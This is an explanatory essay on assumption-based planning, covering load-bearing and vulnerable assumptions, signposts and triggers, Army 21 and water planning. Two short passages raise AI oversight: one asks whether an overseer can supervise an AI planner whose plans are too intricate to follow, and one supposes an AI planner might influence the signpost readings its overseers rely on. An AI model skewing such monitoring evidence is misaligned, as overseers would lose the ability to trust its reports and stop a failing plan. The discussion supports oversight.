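# Assumption-based planning and the monitoring of long-term plans

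## The method in outline and the planning problem it answers

Assumption-based planning is a method for identifying the assumptions a plan depends on and monitoring them while the plan runs. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research institute in California, developed it for the US Army around 1990. It starts from an existing plan. Planners list the plan's assumptions, pick out those that could plausibly fail and would do real damage if they did, and attach to each a warning sign to watch for and actions to take. The method has since spread well beyond the military, and *Adapt or Perish* (Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel, 2013) traces a group of later approaches to planning under deep uncertainty back to it.

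### Planning for the most likely future

A common way to plan for the distant future is to project present trends, as the Army did before RAND's work. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) call this trend-based planning and divide it into four stages. Planners gather data on trends and extrapolate them, select the trends that matter, combine these into a picture of the future (typically one "most likely" world with a few variations), and write a plan for that world. The result is easy to believe because a reader can follow every step from the present to the projected future.

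Whether it is safe to plan for the most likely world depends on how likely that world is. Dewar and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that extrapolation gives a plan a good foundation if the projected world has, say, a 50 per cent chance or better of coming about. That condition is hard to meet over long periods. Suppose a projection combines ten independent trends, each with a 90 per cent chance of continuing. The probability that all ten continue is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. The projected world may still be more likely than any other, but planners who prepare only for that world will probably face a different one.

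Dewar and colleagues separate uncertainty about means from uncertainty about ends, which matters more to the planning problem than distance in time. An army planning for next month knows its goals and only has to choose how to reach them, whereas an army planning in 1993 for the year 2050 could not be sure what its goals would be. During the Cold War, American military planners could assume the Soviet Union would remain the dominant threat for another 10 or 20 years, so ends usually became uncertain only in plans that looked 25 years or more ahead. After the Soviet empire collapsed, ends were uncertain even in the near future, and plans for the next few years had the same weakness as plans for the next generation.

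Two other Cold War planning habits were no safer. In worst-case planning, planners prepared for a war in Central Europe that would escalate to a nuclear exchange, and presumed that forces fit for that war could handle any smaller one. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, a later RAND study for the Army, doubt that this was true even at the time. They also describe "parallel programming", which means paying for every alternative at once, as the United States did when it pursued three routes to an atomic bomb, but few budgets allow this. Dewar and colleagues had also pointed out in 1993 that worst-case planning combines all the threats in a single imagined world, so when one threat recedes, nobody can tell which preparations to change without doing the planning again.

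### From Army 21 to a general method

The Army ran into this problem in Army 21, an exercise in which its Training and Doctrine Command looked up to 30 years ahead to see how the Army might have to fight. RAND began helping in 1987. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed recall that extrapolating that far ahead already seemed dubious by then. Ben-Horin and Schwarz (1988) critically reviewed the concept in *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept*. They considered projections 30 to 40 years out "necessarily highly speculative" and recommended that work at that range compare several contrasting visions.

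Dewar and Levin (1992), in *Assumption-based planning for Army 21*, started from the Army's draft fighting doctrine rather than a forecast. They listed the assumptions the doctrine rested on and surveyed experts for changes in the world that could break them. This approach is appealing because an organisation can find out much more about what it currently assumes than about what the world will be like in 30 years. In the 1993 report, James Dewar, Carl Builder, William Hix and Morlie Levin set the procedure out as five general steps.

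The end of the Cold War helped the method spread by creating demand for ways to plan under uncertainty over any time span. From 1990, RAND worked with the Army's strategic planning office to adopt the method there. Dewar (2002) presented it to a wider readership in the book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which has the same main title as the report. He lists uses in all four of the main US armed services and at least two foreign militaries, in public enterprises from a small non-profit firm to a large water district, and in businesses from a specialty shop to a Fortune 100 company. It is harder to establish how much the method helped these users.

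### The five steps

Dewar, Isaacson and Leed illustrate the steps with a problem that Army officers already know, the defence of a position against an advancing enemy.

Planners first search for the plan's *assumptions*, which are assertions about the future on which the plan rests, whether or not anyone has stated them. The officers, for example, assume that the enemy will come by a particular route. Any plan has a great many assumptions, most of them harmless, so planners keep only those whose failure would force a significant change in the plan. RAND's texts called these "important" until 2002, when Dewar renamed them *load-bearing*, the builders' term for a wall that holds up the floor above.

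In step 2 the planners identify which assumptions could fail. An assumption is *vulnerable* if some plausible event could break it within the *planning horizon*, the furthest date the plan considers. The horizon is needed because any assumption can fail given unlimited time. The event need not be likely. In 1940 the German army went around France's fortified Maginot Line through the Ardennes forest, the kind of route a defender will miss by listing only the probable ones.

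For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, step 3 supplies *signposts*, which are events or measurements that show the assumption is weakening or has failed. The defenders, for example, pick places along the other routes where activity would reveal the enemy. The *monitor* is the person or program that checks the signposts while the plan runs. A signpost also needs a *trigger*, the value at which a stated action or review must begin. RAND's definitions count such a threshold as a kind of signpost, but keeping the two apart is useful because a planner can choose the right thing to measure and still pick the wrong value.

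Step 4 produces *shaping actions*, which are meant to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail where the planners would prefer that. For example, the defenders may try to steer the enemy onto the route they have prepared for. How much an organisation can shape an assumption depends on how much control it has, and it has practically none over some, such as those about the weather.

A *hedging action*, the product of step 5, is something the organisation does now to prepare for the failure of an assumption, without trying to change whether the assumption holds. The defenders hedge when they draw up contingency plans for the other routes. Planners have to find these actions by imagining that the assumption has already failed and planning again from there, which makes this the most laborious part of the method. Dewar explains how hedging differs from shaping with the example of someone who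 has an unreliable car and an important dinner to get to. Taking the car to the garage beforehand would be a shaping action, while arranging to borrow a neighbour's car would be a hedging action.

Steps 1 and 2 must come first, in that order, because planners cannot test assumptions for weakness before finding them. Once planners know which assumptions could fail and how, they can take up steps 3, 4 and 5 (signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions) in any order or all at once. Dewar and colleagues note that planners can work out the hedging actions without signposts, but may need signposts to decide when to carry them out, particularly if a hedge would disrupt current work and the organisation wants clear evidence first.

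An organisation may also stop before completing all the steps. In 1995 an Army general asked RAND to carry out only steps 1 and 2 in testing Force XXI, the Army's concept for its operations in the early twenty-first century. The Army's own planners were to do the remaining steps.

### A test for an existing plan

Dewar describes the method as a "post-planning" tool, which is applied to an existing plan and does not create one. A failure that Dewar and colleagues report explains why the plan has to come first. They tried the method on an early version of the Army's modernisation programme, a ranked list of every improvement in equipment that the Army would want if money were unlimited. The results were unsatisfactory because the list covered just about anything that could happen, so it revealed very little about what the Army expected to happen. Planners reveal their assumptions when they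 choose one thing at the expense of another, and the programme was ready for the method only after the Army had fitted the list to a budget.

The method produces signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions to add to a plan, so planners still need another method to decide what to do if every assumption holds. Dewar and colleagues left that case out deliberately. They thought that detailed schedules for decades ahead discourage people from considering that their goals might change. They wanted planners to concentrate on what to do now and what to watch, and to put off later decisions until they know more.

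In *Tomorrow's Army*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, Echevarria (1998) considered this much better than planning for a single most likely future, but warned that signposts can be faint and contradictory when technology is changing fast. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a defence-policy research group, objected to the general shift toward planning for uncertainty, which it traced to RAND in the late 1980s. It argued that planners had come to treat any remotely possible danger as worthy of attention, and to give too little weight to actual adversaries, interests and trends.

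That criticism covers a broad family of methods, but it does apply to step 2, where planners count an assumption as vulnerable if a plausible event could break it. It applies less strongly than it might, because planners list a danger only if it threatens something their particular plan depends on. Still, a long list of possible failures can use up a budget, and when planners have to shorten the list, Dewar and colleagues themselves resort to probability as one part of a rough measure of risk.

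### An invented example: a town and its river

In an invented example, a town plans its water supply for the next 20 years around one river. The river's yearly flow averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 20, so it lies between 80 and 120 in roughly two years out of three. The reservoir can carry the town through dry years as long as the average flow stays above 90. If the average falls to 90, the plan fails and the town will need a desalination plant, which takes six years to build.

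The load-bearing assumption is that the river's average flow will stay above 90 units. It is vulnerable because a drier climate or new farms upstream could plausibly lower the average within the 20-year horizon. An average of 90 is the plan's *tipping point*, the conditions under which a plan no longer meets its objectives. The town's signpost is the yearly flow past its gauge. An agreement with the farms to limit the water they take would be a shaping action. Reserving a site on the coast now, so that the plant can still be built later, would be a hedging action.

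The six years of construction are the plant's *lead time*, the time between deciding on an action and its taking effect. Because of this lead time, the town has to decide before it needs the plant. If the average were going to reach 90 in year 12, a town that wanted the plant running by then would have to order it in year 6, when the average might still be well above 90.

The town also cannot observe the river's underlying average, only each year's flow. Suppose the council adopts a simple trigger and orders the plant after any single year below 90. If the flows follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a river whose average is still 100 will have such a year about 31 times in 100. Each of these is a *false alarm*, because the trigger fires though the assumption holds. Once the average has dropped to 90, half of all years will still be above 90. Each of those is a *missed alarm*, in which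 the assumption has failed but the trigger does not fire. A better trigger is clearly possible, but the example shows why choosing one takes some care.

The *planner* draws up the plan, and the *overseer* must approve it, watch it and, if necessary, stop it. In the town, the water engineers are the planner and the council is the overseer. The councillors may be unable to forecast the river or check the engineers' model, but they can read a gauge and compare it with a number they agreed on beforehand. Dewar and colleagues intended a similar division of labour for the Army, in which planners identify the changes that could threaten a plan and recommend actions, and leaders decide which actions to adopt.

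In the Army's case, the planners and leaders were people in the same profession, and the leaders could judge much of what the planners told them. An overseer may be much less able to do this, most obviously when the planner is an AI system whose plans are too long or intricate for a person to follow to the end. That overseer could still demand a list of the plan's load-bearing assumptions, with a signpost and a trigger for each, and stop the plan when a trigger fired. But most of the list would have to come from the planner, and the warnings would have to arrive while stopping the plan could still help. This raises the question of whether someone who cannot predict a plan's outcome can supervise it by monitoring its assumptions.

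## Which assumptions a plan depends on, and which of them could fail

The first two steps of assumption-based planning produce a list of assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and planners use only that list in the later steps. If they miss an assumption, nobody will choose a signpost for it, and whoever monitors the plan will have no reason to check whether the assumption has failed.

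### Assertions, true or not

An assertion about the future counts as an assumption if a plan depends on it, whether or not it is true. Dewar and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their 1993 definition because people in the same organisation often disagree about which of their beliefs are facts. The number in "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" came from indirect measurement, though the statement looks like a fact. "The Russian army will be the most significant military threat to the United States" is harder to classify, because some officers would call it a judgement and others would insist it was a fact.

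If planners listed only the doubtful assertions, they would first have to agree on which ones were doubtful, and they would not examine judgements that everyone in the organisation had come to treat as facts. Dewar and colleagues expected the worst disruptions to come from those judgements.

Dewar (2002) later changed the wording slightly. In *A taxonomy of assumptions*, a chapter of his book on the method, he calls an assumption a "judgment or evaluation" about the future. The definition no longer allows for assertions that are facts, which makes sense because the future has not happened yet. An assumption still does not have to be true or false to meet the definition.

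### Explicit and implicit assumptions

An explicit assumption is one that the planners have stated. It is *directed* if a higher authority imposed it, for example when a headquarters tells its planners to assume that NATO will still exist in 15 years. It is *elected* if the planners chose it themselves, for instance by ruling out a major nuclear exchange during the planning period.

An implicit assumption is one that nobody has stated. It is *unrecognised* if the planners failed to notice it, and *suppressed* if they know about it but prefer to keep quiet. Dewar and colleagues found both kinds in the Army's draft doctrine of 1990. The drafters had not noticed that they were counting on the United States to at least match any enemy in long-range weapons. The suppressed assumption was that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years, which one would not expect to see questioned in an Army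 document. Dewar and colleagues take no position on whether suppressed assumptions should stay suppressed, but they want planners to review them now and then, in private if necessary.

Implicit assumptions are the hardest to find, and Dewar and colleagues thought them the most rewarding. To show that a plan rests on one, an analyst has to collect the passages that rely on it, work out how the plan would suffer if it failed, and point out that the planners haven't said what they would do then. This can be controversial because the planners never stated the assumption that the analyst attributes to them.

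An analyst looking for a plan's assumptions can start with statements that record a choice. An army that says "We will stress offensive operations" could have stressed defence instead, so the analyst can ask what the planners believe about the future that makes attack the better option. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is much less useful, because no army would choose the opposite.

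The same reasoning explains why RAND's trial on the Army's unbudgeted wish list of equipment failed. The Army had ranked the items, but the ranking hardly mattered while it intended to buy all of them. Once there was a budget, an analyst could ask what kind of war would make the remaining items the right ones to keep.

RAND had a milder form of this problem with Force XXI. Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) considered it an incomplete plan, so they added a "rationalization" step in which they tried to connect its assumptions about the future with the actions it recommended. This step makes the method usable on a vague plan but somewhat less reliable, because when analysts supply the reasoning that links a belief to an action, some of the assumptions they find may be their own.

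### The negation test

To test whether an assumption is load-bearing, planners suppose the opposite and ask what they would have to change in the plan. The assumption is load-bearing if they would have to change a great deal.

Dewar and colleagues illustrate the test with two assumptions from the Army's draft doctrine. The first was that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. The Army had spent a great deal of energy and money preparing for this, but it would operate in much the same way if it sometimes had to fight alone, so the assumption is not load-bearing. The second was that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective. This assumption is load-bearing, because the doctrine would be in serious trouble if the weapons were ineffective. The test therefore measures how much a plan depends on an assumption, which can differ greatly from how much the organisation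 cares about it.

The result also depends on how planners negate the assumption. Dewar and colleagues use a weak negation of the first assumption, in which the Army sometimes fights without allies. In the strong negation, the Army never has allies again, and the doctrine seems less likely to survive unchanged, if only because someone would have to replace the missing troops and bases. Planners should record which negation they used so that later readers know what they ruled out.

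Dewar and colleagues set no maximum length for the list of assumptions, though they remark that 2,000 would clearly be too many. If the list grows too long, planners can raise the amount of change that counts as "significant" so that fewer assumptions qualify. Dewar and colleagues advise against doing this early, because many load-bearing assumptions will be dropped anyway in step 2 as safe within the planning horizon. They also want the organisation's leaders to approve any cuts, because a planner who deletes an assumption is making a decision on the leaders' behalf.

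### The Army 21 list

RAND drew its first full list of assumptions from Army 21. The researchers collected the documents on the Army's draft doctrine, AirLand Battle-Future, that had appeared by September 1990. They read these for assumptions, then interviewed members of the team at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, that had written them. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions were close to ideal, because the plan was on paper and its authors were available to answer questions.

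The researchers and the drafters agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Dewar and colleagues published nine as a sample. Some were about the enemy, who might come from anywhere but more probably from a less developed country, and might have large numbers of weapons as sophisticated as America's. Others were about the fighting, for example that battlefields would be "nonlinear", with the opposing forces mixed together. The sample also included the two implicit assumptions already mentioned, that the United States would have at least parity in long-range weapons and that those weapons would work.

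In retrospect, Dewar and colleagues thought that only the implicit assumptions in the sample were arguably load-bearing. The drafters had written down 15 assumptions without being asked, but the doctrine could mostly have done without those in the published sample. Nine examples are too few to support a general rule, but the finding is a reason for caution about relying on the assumptions that planners volunteer.

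### What could break an assumption

In step 2, planners look for what RAND calls elements of change, which are events or conditions that differ from today's, could plausibly come about within the planning horizon, and have some bearing on the organisation. The last condition is easy to misjudge. Dewar and colleagues cite the Swiss watchmakers, who produced the first digital watch, decided it was a curiosity with little to do with their trade, and lost their market to the Japanese.

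An assumption can usually fail in several ways. For decades the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list five events that could have ended this: the Soviet threat disappearing, an enemy overrunning Europe, the Europeans asking the Army to leave, American public opinion forcing a withdrawal, and the United States disbanding its army. The Soviet threat did disappear, but planners would not have picked that as the most plausible of the five. Step 2 therefore produces a list of pairs, each containing an assumption and one way it could fail.

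The researchers used a Delphi survey to find elements of change for Army 21. In a Delphi survey, experts answer separately, see one another's answers, and then revise their own. The researchers worried that the experts would simply extend current trends, so they asked each one to imagine waking after 30 years asleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each expert then had to guess the Army's roles, missions and way of fighting. Before guessing, the expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions, none of which could depend on the answer to another.

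The researchers were interested in the questions themselves and never answered them. An expert who uses one of ten questions to ask whether the United Nations has an effective army evidently thinks that it could have one and that this would matter. In the first round, the participants wrote their questions independently. In the second, they saw everyone's questions and chose ten again. In the third, they ranked their ten and explained how each was connected to changes in how the Army would fight. Sixteen people began and 14 finished. All of them worked at RAND, and almost half were serving officers on a fellowship there.

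The researchers then compared the questions with the 23 assumptions and carried four pairs forward.

| Assumption | Main question about the future | Supporting question |
|---|---|---|
| The Army will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability | Is the United States still the world's policeman, alone or as the leading power? | Has the United Nations acquired enough military strength to enforce sanctions? |
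| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any nation have forces that could threaten the United States or its policies? | Is there a rival superpower able to destroy the United States? |
| The doctrine will cover most of what the Army does | Has the Army taken on more missions at home? | Are there environmental threats severe enough for the United States to intervene? |
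| American long-range weapons will be effective | Have there been breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion or transport? | Do projectile weapons still dominate the battlefield? |

The experts' question listed Russia, a rearmed Japan and an "emergent Brazil" as examples of a rival superpower. It did not list China, which American strategists later came to regard as their main competitor. This omission matters less for the method than it would for a forecast, because the assumption of parity would fail in much the same way whichever country caught up. Dewar wrote in 2002 that the assumption of an American lead in long-range weapons had become more secure since RAND identified it. That does not show that RAND was wrong to list it, since step 2 is about what could happen.

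The survey has more serious limits. The researchers counted an event as plausible because an expert was concerned enough to ask about it, so they would have missed any event that no participant thought of. All the participants came from one institution. Dewar and colleagues also had no systematic procedure for matching events to assumptions. The people who ran the survey and the people who compiled the list matched them by discussion, and Dewar and colleagues accept that this introduced some bias. Another team with the same material might well have chosen a different four.

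### Ranking by importance and probability

If too many pairs remain, Dewar and colleagues suggest cutting those with the least risk. They define risk roughly as the assumption's importance multiplied by the probability that it will fail within the horizon.

Suppose a planner rates each assumption's importance from 1 to 10 and multiplies that by its chance of failing to get its risk. An assumption with an importance of 9 and a 2 per cent chance of failing has a risk of 0.18, while one with an importance of 2 and a 30 per cent chance has a risk of 0.6. If there is room for only one, the planner keeps the second and drops the first, even though the first could ruin the plan if it failed. This is the right choice on those numbers, but if the first assumption's true chance of failing is 15 per cent, its risk is 1.35 and it should rank above the second.

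Errors of this kind are likely. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they were overconfident in their judgements. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence. Ranking by risk is most sensitive to overconfidence where the stakes are highest, because a planner who is too sure that a disaster will not happen may give it a probability several times too small. Dewar and colleagues were wary of the ranking for a similar reason, pointing out that planners trimming their lists during the Cold War could easily have deleted the disappearance of the Soviet threat.

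### Failures that do harm only together

Several assumptions may fail at once. If the planners have found M pairs, each failure either happens or does not, so there are 2^M − 1 combinations in which at least one failure happens. That is 15 combinations for the four Army 21 pairs, 1,023 for ten pairs, and more than eight million for 23.

Dewar and colleagues decided that planners should deal with the M failures one at a time, because planning again for every case would take a lot of work. They conceded that some combinations of failures could have important joint effects, and they allowed an exception where somebody can clearly show that a particular combination needs attention. Otherwise, they thought that trying to cover combinations would paralyse planning.

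Checking assumptions one at a time can miss the case where two fail together. The invented town that draws its water from a river needs an average of 90 units a year, and the river supplies 100. Suppose the town also signs a contract to buy up to 15 units a year from a neighbouring town. If the river falls to 80, the contract raises the supply to 95. If the neighbour cannot deliver, the river's 100 units are enough. If both fail, the town has 80 units, 10 fewer than it needs, and a desalination plant would take six years to build.

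The planners apply the negation test to each assumption in turn. The plan survives if the river falls to 80, because the town buys water, and it survives if the neighbour defaults, because the river suffices. Neither assumption is load-bearing, so the planners drop both in step 1. RAND's exception for special combinations helps little here, because planners would look for combinations among the assumptions still on their list. The town could repair the list by writing down a single joint assumption, that the river and the neighbour will together supply at least 90 units, but the planners would first have to notice that the two are connected.

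The chance that both failures occur depends on whether they share a cause. If each has a 10 per cent chance of occurring within the planning horizon and they are independent, the chance of both is 1 per cent. But a regional drought would lower the river and empty the neighbour's reservoir too, so the contract the town bought as insurance against a low river is least likely to supply water when the river is low. If the neighbour defaults in eight out of ten futures in which the river falls, the chance of both is 0.10 × 0.8, or 8 per cent.

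Examining only pairs of failures takes less work than examining every combination. Four failures make six pairs, ten make 45, and 23 make 253. Dewar and colleagues mention a tool for this in a footnote, the cross-impact matrix, a grid in which planners record how each event would affect the others. A team could make 253 quick judgements in a few days, but it would have to do so before the negation test removes anything. Checking pairs would still miss failures that do harm only when three happen together.

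### Searching for combinations by computer

The argument about labour is much weaker when a computer does the work. In *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues describe assumption-based planning as the foundation for a family of quantitative methods for planning under deep uncertainty. The best known of these is robust decision making, also from RAND. Analysts build a computer model of the system the plan is for, list the uncertain inputs with a plausible range for each, and run the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations. They mark the runs in which the plan does badly, and an algorithm then looks for a simple description of those runs, such as "input A is low and input B is high".

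Analysts judge such a description by two numbers. Coverage is the share of bad runs that fit the description, and density is the share of runs fitting the description that are bad. Suppose the town's engineers make 1,000 runs, of which 100 end in a shortage. The description "the river falls below 85" fits 250 runs, including 85 of the bad ones, so its coverage is 85 per cent but its density is only 34 per cent. "The river falls below 85 and the neighbour cannot deliver" fits 90 runs, 80 of them bad, so its coverage is 80 per cent and its density is 89 per cent. The engineers can conclude that a low river leads to shortages mainly when the neighbour also cannot deliver.

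RAND researchers applied this approach to a real water plan as part of a multiyear study with California water agencies (Knopman, Lempert and colleagues, 2008). Water plans have traditionally assumed that rainfall and river flows will keep varying within the same limits as in the past, an assumption engineers call stationarity. In *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, a talk to a climate policy workshop, Lempert (2008) said that "stationarity is dead".

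Lempert and Groves (2010), in *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change*, tested the long-range plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves an area east of Los Angeles. They found that the plan could lead to shortages and high costs when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water by more than the agency expected, and less rain seeped into the local groundwater. A drier climate contributes to all three, so they are likely to occur together, even though a planner considering them one at a time might have thought each manageable.

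Lempert and Groves then tested changes to the plan. Letting the agency adapt as conditions changed removed 72 per cent of the high-cost outcomes. One version removed more than 80 per cent by having the agency expand groundwater storage and water recycling sooner, monitor the balance of supply and demand, and invest further if it saw a shortage coming. These percentages are shares of model runs. They would be probabilities only if the analysts had sampled futures in proportion to their likelihood, and analysts use this method because they do not know how likely each future is.

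So when analysts can model a system, they no longer have a good reason to consider failures only one at a time. But the computer can combine only the uncertainties included in the model. If the modellers treat the agency's legal right to imported water as fixed, no run will include a court taking it away. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, describes how this problem gets worse with time. Modellers openly make simplifying assumptions at the start to keep the calculation manageable, but years later even the insiders who understand the model no longer notice them.

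### How complete the list is

Dewar and colleagues accepted in 1993 that planners cannot know when they have found every load-bearing assumption. They expected lists to improve with repetition, because planners would keep the assumptions from earlier planning cycles and add new ones. In his 2002 book, Dewar recommended showing the list to outsiders under the heading "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which encourages newcomers to add any that seem obvious to them but are missing. He reported that planners found some of the most critical implicit assumptions this way.

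An outside reader can find faulty assumptions in a plan. Echevarria listed five in another American military concept, Rapid Decisive Operations, which called for the United States to use all its forms of national power in one quick campaign. One was that every form of power can work fast, but blockades and sanctions, some of the strongest economic weapons, generally take a long time to have any effect. He recommended that the military adapt RAND's method to find such assumptions earlier.

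According to Dewar, applying the method typically reveals at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, his team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to depend on the economic boom continuing. He was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had fully done so. The story is somewhat persuasive, but it comes from the method's developer, and counting the assumptions that analysts found doesn't show how many they missed.

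Planners could estimate how many assumptions they have missed by having two teams list them separately and comparing the lists. Some software engineers use the same method to estimate how many errors remain in a program after inspection. Suppose one team lists 20 load-bearing assumptions and the other 18, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If it found 60 per cent of all the plan's load-bearing assumptions, its 18 imply a total of 30. The two lists together contain 26, so about four are missing. The estimate is probably too low, because teams often miss the same assumptions, particularly if they work for the same organisation.

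Most of the experimental evidence concerns a different technique, the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised. Members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed and write down the reasons. This reverses the negation test, because the team starts with the failure of the whole plan and looks for the assumption that failed.

People who recommend the premortem usually cite a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which found that people who treated an event as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who treated it as something that might happen. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, the study did not measure whether those reasons were correct, but it is often cited as if it had. Klein wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons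 for future outcomes by 30%". Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* later misreported the increase in the number of reasons as a "30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes" for people who imagine an event has occurred.

In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins gave 178 university students a plan for a campus lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak and had them evaluate it under one of five conditions. Collins reports that the premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is useful to a planner who is too sure of a plan, but it doesn't measure whether the students had found the plan's real weaknesses.

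A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff comes closer to measuring that. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse, which sets off the explosive near the target, to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. The scenario came from a real case, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. Senior faculty members scored the answers. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the catastrophic risks that people in the original case had missed. This is the most relevant result for assumption-based planning, because it compares what people found with what actually happened. But teams of that size mean there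 were only about 17 to 25 of them, all working on the same scenario.

The premortem may also direct attention to the wrong assumptions. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who made basketball or fantasy football predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failure became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined success. They also blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and did no more than the others to improve their results. The finding may not carry over to teams of planners, because the participants were individuals with small goals of their own. If it does, planners will more readily notice that they are assuming the river keeps flowing than that they are assuming their own engineers will finish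 the plant on time. In their work on Army 21, RAND's researchers deliberately chose a similar focus, mainly on assumptions about things the Army had little or no control over.

The key assumptions check, which intelligence agencies teach their analysts, is much closer to RAND's first two steps. Analysts write out a judgement, list the stated and unstated premises behind it, and ask why each must be true and when it would not be. There seems to be little or no controlled evidence on how many hidden premises this uncovers. Veinott (2020) notes that researchers have run few randomised experiments on any technique for evaluating plans. According to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, most national security bureaucracies do not systematically collect the data needed to identify and correct biases in judgement.

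Even planners who find a hidden assumption may have reasons not to mention it. Popper observes that anyone who raises doubts late in the process risks angering a planning group that is under pressure to deliver and pleased with its work. Users of assumption-based planning always raise doubts late, because the method starts from an existing plan. Government officials also worry that their doubts will become public. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) describe holding premortems in the US government in a trusted group and without a written record, partly because news of the exercise might reach the press or Congress and weaken support for the strategy. This lets a few people discuss a suppressed assumption and perhaps change the plan, but it leaves no written record for whoever later has to monitor the plan.

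## What makes a good signpost

Once planners have listed their load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions, they need a signpost to watch for each one. In 1993 Dewar and colleagues defined a signpost as an event or threshold that "clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". Dewar narrowed the definition in his 2002 book, where a signpost signifies that an assumption is "broken or dangerously weak" and that managers or planners should act.

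The two definitions would give the invented town different signposts. Its plan fails if the river's average flow drops from 100 units a year to 90. Clear evidence that the average had slipped to 97 would be a signpost under the 1993 definition but probably not under the later one, because the flow would still be well above 90. The 1993 definition also covers good news. Dewar and colleagues give the example of a book publisher that watches for growth in readership (rising childhood literacy, new bookshops that survive three years, serious books on sale at airports) as well as for decline. Similarly, evidence that the river had become safer would let the town give up the site it had reserved on the coast.

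Under the 2002 definition, every signpost leads to a decision, so the monitor does not collect readings that nobody will use. Planners can get the same benefit under the 1993 definition by attaching a trigger to each signpost, and still watch for small changes in either direction.

### What a signpost is not

Organisations that already track their plans may mistake milestones for signposts. A milestone is a piece of planned work with a date. If the town's engineers secure the coastal site by year 3 as planned, the council learns that the work is on schedule but learns nothing about the river. Milestones are signposts only for assumptions about the organisation's own work. If the town assumes that it can build a desalination plant in six years, late milestones are a sign that this assumption is weakening.

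A performance target is a result the plan should achieve, such as avoiding water rationing. The town might keep meeting this target for some time after the river's average fell below 90, because it could draw down its reservoir.

A forecast is a claim about the future, such as a hydrologist's estimate that the river will average 92 units in year 12, whereas a signpost is something the monitor can observe now. The publication of a new forecast can also be a signpost, because it is an observable event. In Dewar's example of a dinner on a restaurant patio, a morning forecast of rain that evening is a signpost. The town could likewise treat the hydrologist's revised estimates as signposts and would get earlier warnings than its gauge could give. However, the warnings would be only as good as the hydrologist's model, and an overseer who relies on signposts because they cannot judge forecasts would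 again depend on forecasts they cannot judge.

A trigger is a particular value of a signpost, such as a yearly flow below 90 at the town's gauge. In *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019) define a signpost more strictly, as a statistic, meaning a rule that turns raw data into a number. By that definition, "river flow" is too vague to be a signpost. "The average flow over the past ten years" is a signpost, and "the lowest flow in the past ten years" is a different one, though both come from the same gauge. Raso and colleagues also distinguish the quantity that planners want to know, such as the river's true average flow, from the estimate, which is all that planners can calculate.

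### Unambiguous and genuine

Dewar and colleagues used "clear" indication to mean at least that a signpost should be unambiguous and genuine. It should support only one conclusion about the assumption, and it should not result from an attempt to mislead. Their examples of signs that are not genuine are an enemy's false messages, a bank robber's unloaded gun and a buyer's insistence that an offer is final. Misleading signposts would be a worse problem if the planner could influence the readings, as an AI system might.

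Dewar and colleagues expected ambiguity to be the harder problem, and it was when the Army held a workshop to find signposts for Army 21. The participants explored four imagined worlds, in each of which one of the Army's assumptions had failed. In one, the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. An obvious sign of this would be the United Nations intervening in a conflict that the United States would once have settled. Anyone would have little reason to fake such an intervention, but a single one would be weak evidence. Dewar and colleagues thought that even interventions in all of the next seven conflicts would not be conclusive. The United Nations had recently sent troops to Croatia, but this was also doubtful evidence because the conflict was within a country. The participants also considered signs that the Army might turn toward domestic work, such as a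 worsening economy or violent unrest. Despite a determined effort, they found no single event that would clearly show this world had arrived.

Dewar and colleagues concluded that planners have to weigh events that support the change against events that count against it, but left the weighing to judgement. Probability theory offers one way to do it. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the takeover is under way, and expects the United Nations to step in first in 60 per cent of conflicts if it is and in 40 per cent if it is not. Each intervention then multiplies the odds of a takeover by 60/40, or 1.5, and each conflict that the United Nations leaves to others multiplies them by 40/60, or about 0.67. After three interventions in four conflicts, the probability has risen from 10 to 20 per cent. Seven out of seven would raise it to about 65 per cent. These results depend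 on the planner's guesses of 60 and 40 per cent, but making the guesses early fixes how much each event should count before anyone has a stake in the answer.

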